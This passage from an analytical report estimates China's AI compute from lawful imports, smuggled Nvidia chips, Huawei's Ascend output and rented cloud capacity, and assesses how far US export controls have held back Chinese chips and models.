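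Smuggling would produce this pattern. A smuggler has to deceive officials in Malaysia but has less reason to deceive Chinese customs, since China doesn't ban the sale of these chips. Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a case in which the shippers falsely declared the servers as electric components. If officials had missed that shipment, Malaysia's statistics would not have shown those servers leaving.

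There are also innocent explanations. Customs agencies often record imports by the country that made the goods and exports by their next stop. A server built in Malaysia and sent through Hong Kong could then appear as a Malaysian export to Hong Kong and a Chinese import from Malaysia. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) notes that UN trade data treat Hong Kong and China as separate. Malaysia builds many servers. According to TrendForce, Supermicro's new capacity in the state of Johor can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn also has a large plant there. China and Malaysia may also classify the same equipment differently, for instance as servers in one country and parts in the other. Some of the servers may also contain no controlled chips.

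The size of the gap is at least plausible. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases imply a price of $15,000 to $18,000 per H100e. At those prices, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e, around 30% of Epoch's median for all smuggling, which is a believable share for one major route. This compute shouldn't be added to the 660,000, because the same chips may already be in the model, and Megaspeed's missing chips were last known to be in Malaysia.

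### Adding lawful and smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 H100e is roughly a quarter of the compute China had lawfully imported or made by the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 1.2 million H100e, and that 660,000 H100e is roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies about 22 million worldwide. Based on these rounded figures, China's lawfully imported and domestically made compute is about 5.5% of the world's stock, in line with the "just over 5%" in the ownership data.

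The 1.2 million also fits Epoch's other estimates. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 accounts for about 710,000 of it, and lawful imports of the H20 account for about 220,000. That leaves around 270,000 for Nvidia's earlier export chips and everything else.

Adding smuggled chips raises China's total but not the world's, because Nvidia had already sold them to somebody:

| Smuggled H100e | China's total H100e | Share of world compute | Smuggled part of China's total |
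|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low end) | 1.5 million | 7% | 19% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.9 million | 8.5% | 35% |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 2.8 million | 13% | 57% |

The range in the table reflects only the uncertainty about smuggling. The figures for lawful compute and world compute are also uncertain, but this affects China's share less. If Huawei's 2025 output was 400,000 H100e, as Bernstein's chip counts imply, instead of 530,000, China's share would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points.

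The 10% from the imports data falls inside this range. To reach 10% at the end of 2025, China would have needed about 1 million smuggled H100e, or fewer if Cambricon and other domestic designers supplied a significant amount. The imports figure is therefore compatible with the ownership figure, even though it is twice as large. Even the high end of the range, 2.8 million H100e, is little more than half of what Google owned.

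### Horinger as a check from the ground

The chips in these counts should leave physical traces, because they have to be housed and cooled. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) looked for those traces at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China.

They began with satellite images. AI servers produce far more heat than ordinary ones, so the cooling towers and chillers on a roof indicate how much computing equipment a building can hold. They excluded one zone of the campus, which had few cooling units. In the other two zones they found four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power, the power used by the computing equipment. Three of the buildings appeared to be running. Some of their cooling fans left coloured "ghosts" in the images, which happens when the blades are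 moving, and one building had what looked like water vapour above its towers.

*Huawei Horinger*, an entry in Epoch AI's data centre directory, estimates that the site is using 170 megawatts of IT power, after allowing for a reported rack occupancy of about 76%. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. That gives about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

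The images therefore provide evidence about power and activity, but Epoch's figures for the number and type of chips still depend partly on its sales estimates. Horinger weakly supports those estimates, since it would hold about 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, a plausible share for a flagship site. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed it. Three sites of this size would hold around 250,000 H100e, so most of China's compute must be in smaller data centres or in large ones that Epoch has not identified.

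SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has over 1.1 million H100e of compute. That is about 14 times as much as Horinger has, and nearly as much as all the compute China had lawfully imported or made by the end of 2025.

Horinger also needs much more electricity for the same compute:

$$
\text{Horinger: } \frac{170{,}000 \text{ kW}}{81{,}000 \text{ H100e}} \approx 2.1 \text{ kW per H100e}
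$$

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of IT power in September, which works out to a little over 0.8 kilowatts per H100e. So Huawei's site uses about two and a half times as much power per H100e as Colossus 2.

Epoch AI expects the next building to open in early 2028 with Ascend 950DTs, adding 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e. It will look less efficient, at about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, though H100e doesn't account for the 950DT's faster memory. The whole campus would then have 141,000 H100e, still about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

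China has plenty of data centre capacity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. If Ascend chips filled all 24 gigawatts at Horinger's rate, they would provide over 11 million H100e, six times the total estimated above. Most of the capacity must therefore be empty or used for ordinary computing, so a count of Chinese data centres is a poor measure of AI compute unless we also know which chips they contain.

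### Compute outside these totals

The estimate of 1.9 million H100e runs only to the end of 2025, so it excludes the roughly 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so these chips would add about 600,000 H100e if Beijing let them all in, nearly as much as Epoch's median estimate for two years of smuggling. Licence figures are less useful here because, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports, the approvals, granted between December 2025 and May 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

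Rented compute is a larger omission. American law generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad until the November 2026 rule. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e and calls the low end more likely, because the high end far exceeds anything reported.

ChinaTalk's simulation estimates rented compute at about 1 million H100e, which would increase China's compute by at least 80%. That implies a starting total of no more than 1.25 million, close to Epoch's figure for lawful and domestic chips alone. The increase is a little over 50% if the starting total is instead the 1.9 million that includes smuggled chips. China would then have about 2.9 million H100e, or 13% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, assuming the estimates refer to roughly the same date.

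Smuggled and rented compute can be hard to tell apart. Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia serve Chinese customers remotely, so they count as rented, while any of its 50,000 missing chips that reached China count as smuggled. An estimate of rented compute based on Megaspeed's import records would include all 136,000 chips, so adding it to Epoch's smuggling estimate would count some of them twice.

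## Do the estimates show that the export controls work?

Epoch's estimates show that the export controls limit how many AI chips Huawei can make and how fast those chips are. They do not show how much AI compute China would have had without the controls, so they can't measure the controls' full effect. The best Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones despite a large gap in compute.

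### How the controls hold Huawei back

Epoch AI concludes that the controls have slowed Huawei and raised its costs but have not stopped its progress. It attributes most of Huawei's disadvantages to things that Huawei or its suppliers cannot buy.

Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC will probably not get beyond a 5-nanometre-class process this decade (the name labels a generation of technology and no longer refers to a measurement on the chip). SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser. Huawei therefore has to get most of its planned improvement from larger dies or more dies per package, and both raise the risk of defects.

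A smaller share of the dies SMIC makes are usable. Epoch AI's July 2025 essay put its yields below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC for the same class of process. The HBM controls then limit how many of the working dies can become finished chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 90% before the controls to about half by May 2025, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Huawei's conduct supports this account. It obtained TSMC dies through Sophgo and stockpiled foreign memory, which it would have had little reason to do if Chinese suppliers could have met its needs.

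### What China would have had without the controls

The effect of the controls on China's compute is the difference between two quantities:

$$
\text{effect} = \text{compute without the controls} - \text{compute with the controls}
$$

Epoch estimates how much AI compute China has under the controls, but neither its Huawei report nor its July 2025 essay models how much China would have without them. The compute gap between China and the United States doesn't show the controls' effect either, because American companies might well have been ahead anyway.

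It is unclear how Huawei would have fared without the controls. It would have faced a much stronger competitor if Nvidia could have sold its best chips in China, but it would have had more and better chips if it could have used TSMC and bought foreign memory freely. Either change would almost certainly have increased China's total compute.

Orders for Nvidia's H20 give a rough estimate of one part of the controls' effect. IFP, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Chinese technology companies were waiting for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. At about 0.15 H100e each, those chips come to 195,000 H100e. The two largest smuggling cases imply a price of $15,000 to $18,000 per H100e for unrestricted chips, so the same money would have bought roughly 900,000 to 1.1 million H100e. By this measure, the limit on chip speed reduced the compute the buyers could get for their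 money by about four-fifths.

That overstates the loss for companies that mainly run models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* points out that the H20 beats the H100 at some of this work. The calculation also assumes that Nvidia had enough of its better chips to sell.

Some of Huawei's memory shortage would exist even without the export controls, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce everywhere. Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is itself cutting the memory in a future chip. Without the controls, Huawei could have ordered from Samsung and SK Hynix, but it would have had to compete with Nvidia for their output.

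The Chinese government is also keeping chips out. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 would increase China's 2025 total by almost a third, and the United States had already approved their sale. Beijing's refusal may be a reaction to American policy, because a government that expects to lose access to foreign chips has a reason to protect its own chipmakers. How much of this missing compute to attribute to the controls depends on how far American policy explains the refusal.

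### Software and money

Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, software that Nvidia has refined for more than fifteen years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is over a decade younger, and developers complain that it is unstable and poorly documented. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after it could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

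The export controls did not create CUDA's head start, but Epoch calculates the 25-fold gap in output from the chips' rated speeds, so software does not explain it. Immature software makes the gap in useful work even larger. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw speed of Huawei's 950DT but does eight to ten times as much work when training a large model. Communication delays and failures account for much of the difference. He estimates that the GB300 is only about three times as fast for running models.

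Lower revenue could explain more of the gap in compute. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese customers pay little for chatbots and other text services, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, so these firms would probably have less to spend on chips than their US rivals under any export policy.

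Suppose American companies spend five times as much on AI hardware as Chinese companies and get twice as much compute per dollar. They would get ten times as much compute. If lifting the controls let Chinese companies buy at the same price, American companies would still get five times as much because they spend more.

Real spending is harder to separate from the controls. A company that is short of chips can serve fewer paying customers, so the controls may also reduce revenue. Alibaba and ByteDance can also pay for chips with money from their other businesses. The H20 orders and Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e both suggest that Chinese buyers had money for more compute than they could legally get.

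### What the controls leave open to Huawei

Huawei's most ambitious plan is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. A second layer fits more transistors over the same area without shrinking them, and some signals can take a short vertical path instead of crossing the die. Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process this way by 2031. It is starting with phone chips, and reports that folding its 2026 Kirin chip raised density by 54% and cut power use by 41%.

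AI chips are much harder to stack because their dies are larger. If defects occur at the same rate everywhere on a wafer, yield falls exponentially with area:

$$
\text{yield of large die} = (\text{yield of small die})^{\text{large area}/\text{small area}}
$$

Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a phone die of 137 square millimetres. A die of 800 square millimetres would then have a yield of about 12%. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work, but only 1 to 2% of the large ones. For dies of about 400 square millimetres, the size used in the Ascend 950, the same formula gives a yield of 35% for a single die and 12% for a stack. Manufacturers can avoid some of this loss by testing dies before bonding them, but large AI chips also produce far more heat than phone chips.

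The export controls do little to stop the first step. They don't cover most of the bonding tools, and China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonder, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year. The controls do cover some equipment for making vertical connections through a die, which Huawei will need more of if it stacks three or more layers. In any case, Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies in 2028.

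A nearer-term option is to link more chips together. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that Huawei's systems matter more than its individual chips. Huawei's SuperPoD, due in late 2026, connects up to 8,192 Ascends, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips. A full SuperPoD would have about 4,100 H100e, compared with around 180 for a rack of Nvidia's Blackwells.

In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot do that for thousands of chips, so it puts 64 in a rack, joins 16 racks into a pod, and connects eight pods through another layer of switches. Data going between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. Congestion is less of a problem for models built from many small "experts", because the messages between them are tiny. Huawei has not published measurements of how well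 the system handles other work.

Better networks also cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough for only 39 full SuperPoDs.

The controls may help Huawei improve its software, because they push Chinese developers onto Ascends and Huawei learns what to fix from the problems those developers run into. This process has begun, though Epoch considers it to be at an early stage. In December 2026 DeepSeek open-sourced DeepInfer, the software it uses to run models on Ascends, as Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*.

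### Which chips train Chinese models

In a July 2025 essay, Epoch AI examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips appeared in January 2024.

It is difficult to bring that percentage up to date, because many developers don't say what they use. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the hardware for at least 40% of top models. But individual cases show that large training runs on Chinese chips are now possible. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham estimates the calculations required by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters active at once and the number of tokens in the training data:

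$$
6 \times 48 \text{ billion} \times 35 \text{ trillion} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{25}
$$

This is about half of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Cunningham considers Meituan's account technically feasible and thinks the chips were similar to Huawei's 910B, because Meituan described them as having less memory than Nvidia's H800. He notes that LongCat-2.0 performs below the leading models.

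China Telecom followed in November 2026 with a model that it trained from the start on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026). The model has 285 billion parameters, of which only about 17 billion are active at once.

China's strongest developers still seem to prefer Nvidia for their largest training runs. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, studied the skills six companies were hiring for. Their best guess is that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from text. Developers use domestic chips more for post-training, which refines the model afterwards. A Huawei-led team reportedly post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James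 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*).

The July 2025 finding therefore needs some revision. Chinese chips can now support large pre-training runs, but there is little evidence that they produced China's best models.

### Whether less compute has meant weaker models

Epoch AI measures model quality with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to Epoch, every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

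Evidence from 2026 points towards the lower end of that range. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This gap is only a rough guide to China's position, but Chinese companies make several of the leading open-weight models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index just after its release in July, behind two American models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for at least another six months.

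The gap is wider in some areas. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

A lag of a few months does not prove that the controls failed. With more compute, Chinese developers might have built models as good as American ones, or better. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, after the first rules on AI chips, so it has no earlier period as a baseline.

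One good model is also weak evidence about a country's total compute. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, if Moonshot used as much training data as Meituan did. Those chips equal 25,000 H100e, or little more than 1% of what China had at the end of 2025. The final run may take a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model, but even several such projects would need only a small part of the national total. A shortage could do more harm by limiting how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve.

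Some Chinese developers do report a shortage of computing power. According to Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power was the biggest constraint in building it. He may prefer to blame the hardware rather than his team. He also said the company had responded by redesigning its whole system, making it 55 times more efficient in two months, so the shortage may have both held MiniMax back and pushed it to improve.

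### The argument over H20 and H200 sales

Huang argued for years that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei and that the United States would do better to keep selling there. Epoch's ownership data support part of this argument, since Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of compute by the end of 2025.

But those data exclude smuggled chips. Huawei made about 710,000 H100e in 2024 and 2025, while China lawfully imported about 220,000 H100e of H20s. Adding Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e, most of it probably from Nvidia, brings the import total to 880,000. Nvidia's chips may therefore still have added more compute than Huawei's over the two years. At the low end of the smuggling estimate, Huawei's chips would have added more.

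The sales rules also probably do not explain most of Huawei's growth. If HBM limits how many chips Huawei can make, it would probably have made a similar number even with Nvidia in the market. Huang's argument is more convincing for the longer term. Without competition from Nvidia, Huawei can charge more and gains users who help it improve CANN, but a count of H100e measures neither benefit.

Reopening sales has not won back the market so far, because Beijing kept most of the H200s out.

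Chris McGuire argues against H200 sales in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch's figures are consistent with this. Three million H200s equal three million H100e, more than three times Huawei's expected output in 2026. Epoch expects Huawei to make just under one million H100e with Chinese HBM in 2028.

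The actual rule allows far fewer chips. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates the limit at about 890,000 chips, which would still provide slightly more compute than the chips Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

McGuire also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That claim is too strong given Epoch's estimates. A hundred times Huawei's 2025 output would be 53 million H100e, which is more than half of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make even in 2028.

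Epoch's numbers are less useful for judging what Chinese companies would do with more chips. McGuire expects H200 sales to help them close the gap with American models, and IAPS also concludes that the sales would seriously boost China's frontier AI. The effect depends on which companies get the chips and whether a lack of compute is limiting their models. Asia Society argues that Chinese companies have adapted so thoroughly that tighter controls would now achieve less. Checking this would require estimates of China's compute under the present rules and under stricter ones, and of how much the difference would affect Chinese models.
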